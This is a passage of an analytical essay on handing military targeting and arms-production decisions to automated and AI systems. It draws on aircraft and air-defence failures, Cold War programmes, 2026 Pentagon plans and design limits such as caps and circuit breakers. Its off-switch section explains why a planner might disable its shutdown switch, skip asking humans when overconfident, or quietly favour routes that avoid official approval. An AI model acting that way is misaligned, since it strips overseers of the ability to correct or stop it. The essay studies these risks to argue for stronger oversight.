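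On 29 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A pair of cockpit switches would have stopped MCAS from moving the tail by cutting power to the motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out the cause of a confusing emergency while struggling to keep the aircraft in the air.

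After that crash, pilots learned about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the switches that cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the backup hand wheel. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, American accident investigators found that pilots in both crashes and the earlier near miss did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the danger. Boeing had relied on pilots to guard against a fault it had not explained to them.

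A rule that compared the two sensors would have been a better safeguard than expecting pilots to react faster. It could have kept MCAS off whenever the sensors disagreed, without determining which one was right. This works for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. However, a missile defence system that stopped whenever two sensors disagreed might let a real missile through.

### When the human is wrong and the machine is right

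Giving people more control does not always make a system safer. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship used Aegis, an air-defence system with automatic functions much like Patriot's, but the US Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement than the army did with Patriot.

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis on the Vincennes correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. The navy's investigation, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, blamed stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data".

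The first official account contained the same mistake. The Pentagon initially said that the airliner was diving and had left its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The newspaper's editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. A quick comparison between the two ships might have prevented the shootdown, just as comparing displays with sensors had exposed the false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980.

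Whether an override helps also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. A good supervisor catches eight of the ten but also overrules 1% of the 990 correct decisions, which is about ten. The override therefore leaves about twelve wrong decisions instead of ten.

The errors may not be equally serious, though. If the supervisor can only delay an attack, the ten unnecessary interventions may do little harm compared with eight mistaken strikes. If the crew of the Vincennes had been able to veto a launch but not order one, they could not have shot down an aircraft that the system had correctly identified as civilian. They also could not have fired on an attacking fighter that the system had mistaken for an airliner.

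### When a system would gain by asking first

The machine did not resist human control in any of these cases. A planner that understood its off switch might have a reason to disable it, because a system that is off cannot achieve its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines how to remove that reason. In its model, a robot tries to do what a human wants but is not sure what that is. The human can press the robot's off switch, and the robot can disable it. The robot does better to leave the switch alone, provided that the human is not too irrational, because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the robot was about to do something wrong.

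*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out three choices. The robot can act, which has a value *u* that it does not know. It can shut itself down, which has a value of zero. Or it can let the human, who does know *u*, decide whether the action should go ahead. If the human always chooses correctly, the expected gain from asking is

gain = *E*[max(*u*, 0)] − max(*E*[*u*], 0)

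where *E* means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The gain can never be negative. It comes from the cases where the human would stop an action that the robot would otherwise have taken, or allow one that it would have given up.

Suppose a planner wants to switch a chemical plant from fertiliser to explosives. The change is worth 10 if it is what the government wants and −20 if it is not. If the planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the change is harmful, acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the government will block the change if it is harmful. The basic game does not charge the robot for waiting, but in practice waiting often costs something, so the last column assumes that it costs 1:

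| Planner's estimate of the chance of harm | Act at once | Ask first | Ask first, with a delay that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

As the planner becomes more certain, it gains less by asking a human, and at complete certainty it gains nothing. If waiting lowers the planner's payoff by 1, it asks only when it estimates more than a 5% chance of harm. If waiting lowered the payoff by 5, as it might in a fast-moving war, the planner would ask only above a 25% chance.

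Human mistakes can similarly give the planner a reason not to ask. If waiting has no downside and the planner estimates a 20% chance of harm, it should ask unless the human makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time. If it estimates only a 1% chance, it should stop asking once the human is wrong more than about 2% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

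This calculation depends on the planner's confidence, even when that confidence is misplaced. A planner that counted the same evidence several times could assign a 99.9% probability to a harmful change being good. It would then calculate that asking would gain it only 0.02, so even a tiny delay would be a reason not to ask. The planner would therefore be least likely to consult anyone about its most confident mistakes.

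The game poorly describes simple rule-based systems. The six rules about the moon do not calculate the value of anything, and they would stop if somebody cut the power. A planner could also avoid human control without touching the switch. If one supplier's orders needed an official's approval and another's did not, a planner that penalized delay would favor the second supplier, even if nothing in its program represented the resulting loss of government control.

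Engineers can put the override switch where the system cannot reach it, and for weapons they should. The system then could not disable the switch, but somebody would still have to decide to use it.

### Why stopping gets harder as people rely on the system

After Patriot shot down the F-18, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This override was effective, but a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", as Hawley put it. By chance, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, and the coalition was not harmed by the lost protection. A commander who expected more missiles would have found the choice much harder.

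Suppose a suspected fault will cost 100 units if it is real and nobody stops the system. If stopping costs *C*, it is worthwhile when

chance that the fault is real × 100 > *C*

Suppose leaving a faulty system running would do 100 units of harm. When the system is new, stopping it might do only 1 unit of harm, because experienced staff can take over the work. A 2% suspicion that it is faulty would then be enough reason to stop it. Ten years later, those staff have retired, other departments have stopped keeping their own records, and factories hold smaller stocks because the system delivers on time. If stopping it would now do 30 units of harm, the suspicion has to exceed 30%.

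Collecting that much evidence takes time. If the suspicion starts at 1% and doubles every week, it passes 30% after five weeks. Operators who are just as careful as before would therefore let the more mature system run for several more weeks with a fault that would once have made them stop it almost immediately.

A human override is harder to use when the same system controls both weapons and supplies. An officer who distrusts the system's choice of targets may hesitate to stop it if that would also halt deliveries of ammunition, fuel and food. Engineers could provide separate switches, but stopping only the weapons might leave the factories working from an incorrect estimate of what the army needed. Stopping only the factories would be safe until stocks ran out.

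Shutting the system down is also likely to be most dangerous in a crisis, when an enemy could attack while the defences were off. An enemy that knew this might provoke false alarms in the hope that nervous officers would shut the system down.

Governments could make an override less disruptive through regular practice, much as Bainbridge suggested for factory operators. If a ministry ran its factories without the system for one week a year, some staff would still know how to do it, and the ministry would learn which deliveries failed first. But the practice week would reduce production, and a government that felt threatened would be tempted to cancel it.

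## How much authority has been delegated so far

As far as is publicly known, no country has put one system in charge of both its weapons and its factories. But armed forces have wanted machines to run parts of a war since at least the early 1980s. The best available evidence of whether anyone would go further is what they handed over to machines and what they kept for people.

### The battle manager of 1983

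*Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence, including expert systems. DARPA thought ordinary military computers were too rigid. In one recent war, an automatic aircraft-tracking radar faced an enemy who owned the same model. The enemy's aircraft approached in groups of four and then turned off in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of each group until it had lost all four aircraft, and programmers took several days to correct it. DARPA hoped people could change an expert system's rules much faster, although XCON's maintainers found its rules harder to change as they multiplied.

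One of the plan's three demonstration projects was a battle management system for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. It was supposed to work like this:

1. The system combines all reports into a picture of the enemy's forces and its own side's.
2. It lists what the enemy may intend, with the likeliest intention first.
3. It proposes several responses and simulates the outcome of each.
4. It rates the outcomes by damage to the enemy, protection of its own side and the rules of engagement.
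5. The commander chooses a response.
6. The system writes the operation plan, sends it out and compares the results with its simulation.
7. After each phase of the battle, it revises its own rules.

DARPA estimated that this would take about 20,000 rules, at a time when the average expert system had 2,000. The design resembles the decision cycle of a system with joint authority, except that a person makes the choice and the system has no power over production. The plan hardly mentions arms production and treats smarter factories mainly as a commercial benefit for American industry.

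The commander would also have had less choice than it appears, because the system would have supplied the picture of the situation, the options, the forecasts and the ratings. An officer who suspected a mistake in the picture would have found the same mistake in the options, forecasts and ratings.

DARPA expected defence against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, since people would be too slow. The same passage says the factors affecting defence decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

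A year later, a panel of Pentagon advisers chaired by Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had helped to create Dendral, reviewed the military uses of machine intelligence. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) listed battle management, missile defence and logistics among the seven most valuable, but described a wide gap between laboratory demonstrations and real operations. A typical demonstration had 100 rules and could take a day to answer, while a life-or-death system would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The panel warned that collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined, and its members could not agree on how soon any of this would work.

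Some developers were more confident. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted a General Electric researcher as saying that his team's program could consider "almost everything that will have a bearing in a battle". The moonrise argument concerns the factors that such a program does not consider.

### What the armed forces installed

The navy got its battle management systems in a more modest form. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, engineers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor in 1985 and 1986. The room received the same live data as the headquarters, but the engineers isolated it so nothing it did could affect real operations. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, and the first of its five expert systems went into service helping officers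 monitor ships.

A related system went to sea in 1986, although it could not yet keep up with events in real time. Many of its university developers had no security clearance and worked with invented data that they hoped looked realistic. Twice a year they gave the navy a new version to try. This was tolerable for a tool that gave advice, but if the system had been firing weapons, the first realistic test of each version would have been in the fleet.

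The air force's project, an assistant for fighter pilots, combined several expert systems with different objectives, and these sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Its engineers eventually added a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. If a system had joint authority over weapons and production, with no pilot to guide it, its designers would have to decide in advance which objective should take priority, for instance when producing more missiles would mean delaying factory repairs.

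DART, the logistics planner from the first Gulf War, came out of the same programme. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and the military used it in 1991 to help move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. By 1995, according to one estimate, it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. DART checked whether transport plans were feasible and suggested better schedules, but people decided what to send and what to do with it.

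By 1991 the United States had used AI both to plan naval operations and to move supplies. The systems were separate and advised human staff. This restraint is only weak evidence of what a government would do now, because the technology of the time allowed little else. DARPA's programme never produced the general machine intelligence it sought, and the agency cut its AI spending sharply from 1987. Nobody therefore had to decide whether to let a battle manager with 20,000 rules operate without a human commander.

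### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a shield against nuclear missiles. It was the clearest case of a government seriously considering a machine that would fight a nuclear battle without people. *Computing, research, and war*, a later article by computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, said that the project required an intelligent system that would find and destroy targets more or less instantly, with no human intervention.

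Many people in the profession objected. Jonathan Jacky wrote an article for The Atlantic in June 1985 explaining that software would be a serious problem for the shield. Jacky believes it was the first in a popular magazine to do so (*Against artificial intelligence in weapons*). David Parnas, who had served on the project's panel on computing for battle management, explained in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) why he expected the project to fail. One reason was that a nuclear battle would be over before anyone could correct a programming error. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* argued that a defence fast enough to stop missiles would make an accidental war more likely.

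In 2017 Bundy used this episode to argue more generally that people use AI systems for tasks the systems cannot do. AI systems tend to be excellent at one narrow task and useless at everything else, but people who watch a machine beat a Go champion assume that it must be clever in other ways too. A medical program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge, or a self-driving car may crash in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Such mistakes can kill individuals, but Bundy argued that they can threaten humanity only if people are foolish enough to give such a machine the power to "unleash weapons of mass destruction".

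The Strategic Defense Initiative reportedly came close to giving an automated system authority over weapons. Satellites would have detected Soviet missiles as they took off, and X-ray lasers in space would have destroyed them before they reached orbit, too quickly for anyone to check the warning. People had been able to prevent retaliation during earlier false alarms.

Bundy does not explain how shooting at a missile that wasn't there would start a war. It might do so because this kind of laser drew its power from a nuclear explosion. A false alarm could therefore have set off nuclear weapons in space, and Soviet officers would have had only minutes to decide what the explosions meant.

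Bundy credits the computer scientists with winning the argument, after which the government quietly turned the project into something more sensible. They may well have helped, but the X-ray laser also performed badly in tests, the full shield would have been enormously expensive, and the Soviet Union collapsed. It is therefore hard to tell whether Washington gave up the idea because it was dangerous or because it was impractical. This matters because most of the practical obstacles to automation are now much smaller.

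Some of Bundy's reasoning is also out of date. He expected AI to remain a collection of specialised machines, but a single language model can now manage a simulated business and play the leader of a nuclear power. His main conclusion still holds because it depends on what the machine controls, and a general system that makes a mistake with nuclear weapons is as dangerous as a narrow one. However, it may understate the danger of letting a machine control factories, as the example of fertiliser plants switched to explosives showed.

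### Perimeter and the doomsday device

The Soviet Union did build something close to an automatic system for nuclear retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers considered a fully automatic system, but the leadership would not go that far. The system they built instead, called Perimeter, entered service in 1985 and kept a few people at the last step:

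1. In a crisis, the high command gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Communication with the high command fails.
4. If all three conditions hold, the decision passes to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch special rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

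Perimeter's conditions are much safer than the six rules about the moon, because neither a strange radar echo nor a broken telephone line is enough to meet them. Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, argued that leaders had less reason to act on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

It is uncertain how much of a safeguard the officers provide. In the situation Perimeter was built for, they would be under attack and cut off from their superiors, with instructions to launch. Petrov disregarded his instructions, but he could telephone other people and ask what they saw. Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from a few retired officers and engineers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, but outsiders can't confirm whether people still have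 the same role in it.

J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who has written a book about machine ethics, said in an interview that it was unlikely but conceivable that AI would cause human extinction. If it happened, he said, some military would probably have made the AI part of a doomsday device to deter attack, and another would have tried to call its bluff.

In Storrs Hall's scenario, the machine works as intended and carries out its builders' threat. The scenario is still relevant to systems with ordinary faults, because it gives a government a reason to leave out the override. A threat to retaliate is more convincing if nobody can lose their nerve and cancel it. But without an override, the machine would also carry out the threat after a false alarm.

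There are two reasons to doubt that many governments would build a fully automatic nuclear retaliation system. Such a system can deter only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Soviet leaders also had as strong a motive to build one as any government is likely to have, yet they left the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

### Targeting, factories and procurement in late 2026

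Armed forces now routinely use AI to find targets. The best-known American system is Maven, supplied by the software company Palantir. It combines reports from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how an American army corps used it. The corps found that about 20 people using the software could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack a target, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

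People still approve the targets in this arrangement, but they have less and less time to do it. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI might select targets faster than humans could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Missile defences such as Patriot and the anti-missile guns on warships can already fire by themselves.

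Weapons factories also use AI, mostly to schedule work, predict shortages and find faults. Palantir, which also supplies software for choosing targets, sells factory software called Warp Speed. It announced in 2024 that the first customers included the weapons makers Anduril and L3Harris.

The two products share a supplier, but this is far from giving one system joint authority over weapons and production. They have different users, and a factory manager still needs a contract before making more missiles. An automatic connection that turned targets found by one program into production orders in the other would bring them closer to joint authority. There is no public evidence of such a connection. It would probably be easier to build between two products from the same company, and a buyer might see it as a useful feature.

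The Pentagon has said that it wants to connect fighting and production more closely. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set up several urgent projects. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Open Arsenal, a separate project, is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into new weapons in hours instead of years. That would speed up production, which is currently by far the slower half of the decision cycle.

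A planned military command goes further. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Soldiers, engineers and companies would work together in short cycles, so that combat experience quickly changed what the military bought. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, which says that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission of bringing the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. A four-star officer will lead the command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

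This is the closest any public plan comes to joint authority, and people hold that authority. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, which would spread authority among many officers and could limit the damage from any one mistake. But the command will need software to track how many drones have been used, lost and ordered. Staff who now have to telephone another department before changing an order would be able to check the data themselves, and so would any AI agent they gave access to it.

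In the United States, the division of work in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Decision | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Processes warning data | The president gives the order and officers carry it out |
| Choosing targets for ordinary strikes | Finds and ranks possible targets | Commanders set the limits and staff approve targets |
| Firing at incoming missiles | Can detect, select and fire | Crews switch on the automatic mode and can stop it |
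| Buying weapons | Analyses data and drafts documents | Officials choose and Congress provides the money |
| Running an arms factory | Schedules work and predicts shortages | Managers decide what to make under their contracts |

Software routinely makes the final decision only in the third row. It does so because a missile arrives within minutes or seconds and the machine's task is narrow. Other countries may divide the work differently, and secret programmes may exist. Ukraine's points scheme, for example, already uses a formula to link confirmed strikes to the supply of drones, although people run it.

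### Rules about human control

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It applies to weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many new designs.

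The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says that nobody has clearly defined what level of human judgment is appropriate. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that the meaning of "autonomous weapons" is also disputed. It is therefore unclear whether an officer with 72 seconds for each target would satisfy the directive.

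In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would make the requirement more exact. Among other things, it would oblige the Pentagon to give operators:

- a way to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data to monitor what the weapon is doing
- a record of how it selected its targets

The draft was not yet law when the Arms Control Association described it that summer. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and would leave testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it is an attempt to control their spread rather than prevent it.

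The American defence act passed in December 2024 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate draft would turn this into a prohibition on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed forbidding AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the Senate draft does not include that ban. Under the draft, a president could therefore decide to launch and let AI choose the targets.

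International rules are at an earlier stage. After 13 years of talks, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva decided on 21 November 2026 to start work on rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to produce a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

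Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. If Bessent's account is right, the promise is broader but harder to hold anyone to than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

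All these rules and promises cover the use of force, not what a system may tell factories to make. A government could comply with all of them by having an officer approve each strike, and still let software decide on its own how many missiles to build. The software would not have joint authority, but most of the production failures could still happen, including the bullwhip effect and the planner taking resources from civilians.

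### Whether institutions would refuse

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI catastrophe make incompatible assumptions about people, that they are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar objection. It argues that a system would have to work well in less important jobs before anyone gave it important ones. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail in those early jobs and would not be given more important ones.

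The history gives this objection considerable support. The navy tested its battle manager in an isolated room. The Soviet leadership rejected full automation even for retaliation after the leaders themselves were dead. Neither institution was especially cautious about weapons in general, but both would not let a machine make the final decision.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and because armies face different pressures. A company that releases a dangerous product loses customers, whereas a defence ministry may lose a war if it waits for better tests. A system that passes easier tests may also behave badly when given wider powers. The planner with a narrow objective did well while it controlled only the military's share of industry, so years of testing in that role would have led officials to give it more authority.

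Competition can push cautious governments into automating. Suppose that a system gives a country an advantage worth 10 if its rival has none, and costs the rival 10. Every such system also creates a risk of accidental war that costs both countries 4:

| | Rival does not automate | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not automate | 0 | −14 |
| Country automates | 6 | −8 |

The figures are the country's own results. Each country does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both end up at −8, although both would have preferred to leave things as they were. This can happen even if both governments understand the risk exactly. The example assumes that automation gives an advantage. If an unreliable system loses battles, the pressure to automate disappears, and Pinker's confidence in testing seems much more justified.

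Joint authority could also arrive in small steps, none of which anyone would describe as handing over control. Suppose it requires eight extensions of a system's powers, and each has an 80% chance of approval each time officials propose it. The chance that all eight pass at the first attempt is only 17%, but officials can propose a rejected extension again. If they make one proposal a year and nobody ever reverses an approval, the process takes ten years on average. If accidents also led the ministry to withdraw one extension every other year, the average would rise to about 24 years. Withdrawals would have to be as common as approvals to keep the system's powers from growing over time.

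In 2026 the United States took several steps that can each look reasonable. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had put one manager in charge of the Pentagon's portfolio of unmanned systems for both attack and defence. The Autonomous Warfare Command followed in September. In November, a memo set out to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

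Each of these steps addresses a real problem, since soldiers can die when purchasing is slow. None of them gives a machine authority that a person had before. But they reduce the number of offices and approvals between a decision to fight and a decision to build, and someone might have noticed a mistake at any of these.

Some checks can also be removed without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon wants Congress to give the new command its own purchasing powers, and planned to discuss them with lawmakers by the end of December. But according to the November memo on the command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law.

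The gradual expansion of a system's authority is easier to stop if someone keeps track of each extension. Each one looks small compared with the one before it, but an official who compared the system's present powers with those of ten years earlier would see the difference at once. Few approval procedures require that comparison. A review under Directive 3000.09, for example, covers a weapon, but no equivalent review covers everything that one piece of software has come to control.

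## Design limits that keep errors from growing

Even a government that wanted one system to run its weapons and factories could limit how far a mistake spread. Engineers in other dangerous fields do this by dividing powers, capping rates, requiring two sources to agree, and stopping automatically when something looks wrong. Some of these measures lower the gain of the decision cycle, so that errors shrink. Others only limit the harm until somebody finds the cause. All of them have drawbacks, and with weapons the drawback is often that they don't fire when they should.

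### Separate authority for production and weapons release

The simplest limit is to let one organisation decide what factories make and another decide when to fire weapons. Each would then have to accept the same wrong estimate of the threat before it affected both decisions.

In the loop with an overall gain of 1.2, a 10% overestimate of the threat led to 15% too much production. A separate production office could make its own, correct estimate and plan for the average of that and the weapons command's estimate. It would then overestimate the threat by only 5% and produce 7.5% too much, which would lower the gain to 0.6. But if the office copied the weapons command's estimate, the gain would stay at 1.2.

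The United States divides authority over nuclear weapons in this way. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds the warheads, while the armed forces keep them for most of their lives. This division did not restrain production in the 1960s, when a civilian agency also built the warheads but the American arsenal passed 30,000, largely to meet the military's requirements. Separation therefore protects better against one faulty program than against a belief that both organisations share. It also slows coordination, a problem that the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to reduce.

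### Caps on rate and quantity

Capping how fast orders can grow helps against the bullwhip effect, which in the earlier example turned a 10% rise in missile use into a 640% rise in component production. If nobody in that supply chain can raise an order by more than 20% in a week, component production peaks at about 173 sets a week instead of 740, and nobody runs out of stock. Some experimental evidence supports such limits: in the Beer Game, a budget reduced the costs of GPT-5 mini's ordering agents by a quarter.

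The cap causes shortages when a surge in demand is real. If a war suddenly raised missile use from 100 a week to 1,000, the depot would run out in about two days, and its orders would not reach 1,000 a week until the 13th week.

A cap on quantity limits the harm directly. If a system may make 20 strikes before people have to renew its allowance, a bad rule can cause at most 20 wrong strikes. The right number depends on the weapon. Twenty mistaken strikes by small drones would be terrible but would kill far fewer than a million people. For nuclear weapons, even a cap of one would be too high.

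### Independent sensors and the always-and-never requirement

Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought that American forces had met these demands less well during the Cold War than people believed, but better than anyone should have expected. The two demands pull against each other. Suppose each missile sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods and misses 5% of real attacks, and that different sensors' errors are unrelated:

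| Rule for firing | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either of two is enough | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the missed attacks. With three sensors, both kinds of error are rarer than with one, so spending more on sensors can ease the trade-off. But if a tenth of the false alarms had a cause that affected every sensor, two sensors would agree on a false alarm about 0.11% of the time, 11 times the rate in the table.

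Shared faults can be hard to foresee. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes seven American warhead designs that turned out to share an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive ageing.

A modern American warhead has several safeguards that work in different ways:

1. A barrier keeps stray electrical energy, such as lightning, away from the parts that cause a detonation.
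2. Two switches called stronglinks control the way through the barrier. One opens only when a person enters a special pattern, which the weapon does not store. The other opens only when sensors detect the expected flight path.
3. A part called a weaklink, which the weapon needs in order to detonate, fails under less heat or force than the barrier and the switches. A fire hot enough to destroy the locks will already have disabled the weapon.

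The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any one accident.

The human signal is necessary because an accident can resemble an attack. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the parachute of one of its two nuclear bombs opened. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that such an accident can reproduce the conditions of a deliberate drop, so flight sensors alone can't distinguish the two. A system with joint authority could have a similar lock, with launchers that require a signal held only by people outside the software. The software then couldn't cause a launch just by misreading the situation.

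Donnell counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Most happened before the modern design was in use, so that record is due in large part to older safeguards and luck. Donnell also argues that nobody can establish this kind of safety by testing, because there are too many possible accidents. Designers rely instead on physical facts, such as the temperature at which a material melts.

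Safety devices can also stop a weapon from working. The W47, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had a mechanical safety device because a pause in nuclear testing had kept its designers from developing a version that was safe without one. Corrosion later kept many of these devices from completing the arming process. According to Miller and colleagues, a large fraction of the warheads would have been duds. A new fission trigger that was safe by design solved the problem.

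Better engineering can improve both safety and reliability, but it can be expensive. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, estimated that a safer Trident missile and warhead would cost several billion dollars and require a few nuclear tests, with little effect on operations. When design aims conflicted, the Pentagon's 1987 requirements ranked nuclear safety first and reliability fourth.

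### The record of trading halts since 2010

Automatic halts are meant for loops that run too fast for people to stop. The flash crash of 2010 showed that the halt on American exchanges was badly set. It stopped all share trading if the Dow Jones index fell 10% before 2:30 p.m., but the crash began at 2:32 and the index fell only about 9% before recovering. Under the rules that replaced it, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% by 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% at any time.

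The new rules took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from trading firms, gives these figures:

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
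| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but the halts may have made trading more orderly. Second-to-second price swings soon subsided when trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and the World Federation of Exchanges also judged them effective. Both groups represent the industry that runs the halts, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

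Halts can also speed up the fall they are meant to stop, because a trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell at once, which brings the closure nearer. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market reached both levels twice within four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that analysts thought the levels were too low and too close together. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a rush to sell ahead of the halts in March 2020, when the levels were further apart.

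A weapons planner could react to a halt like those traders. If it took into account that the hundredth strike in a day would trigger a halt, it might rush to make its most valuable strikes first.

A halt also has to reach every connected system. In March 2020 the main futures exchange halted trading manually about a minute after the stock exchanges did, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in between. According to the SEC, the American exchanges also agreed to review their halt system after any 5% fall, which lets them learn from near misses.

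### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

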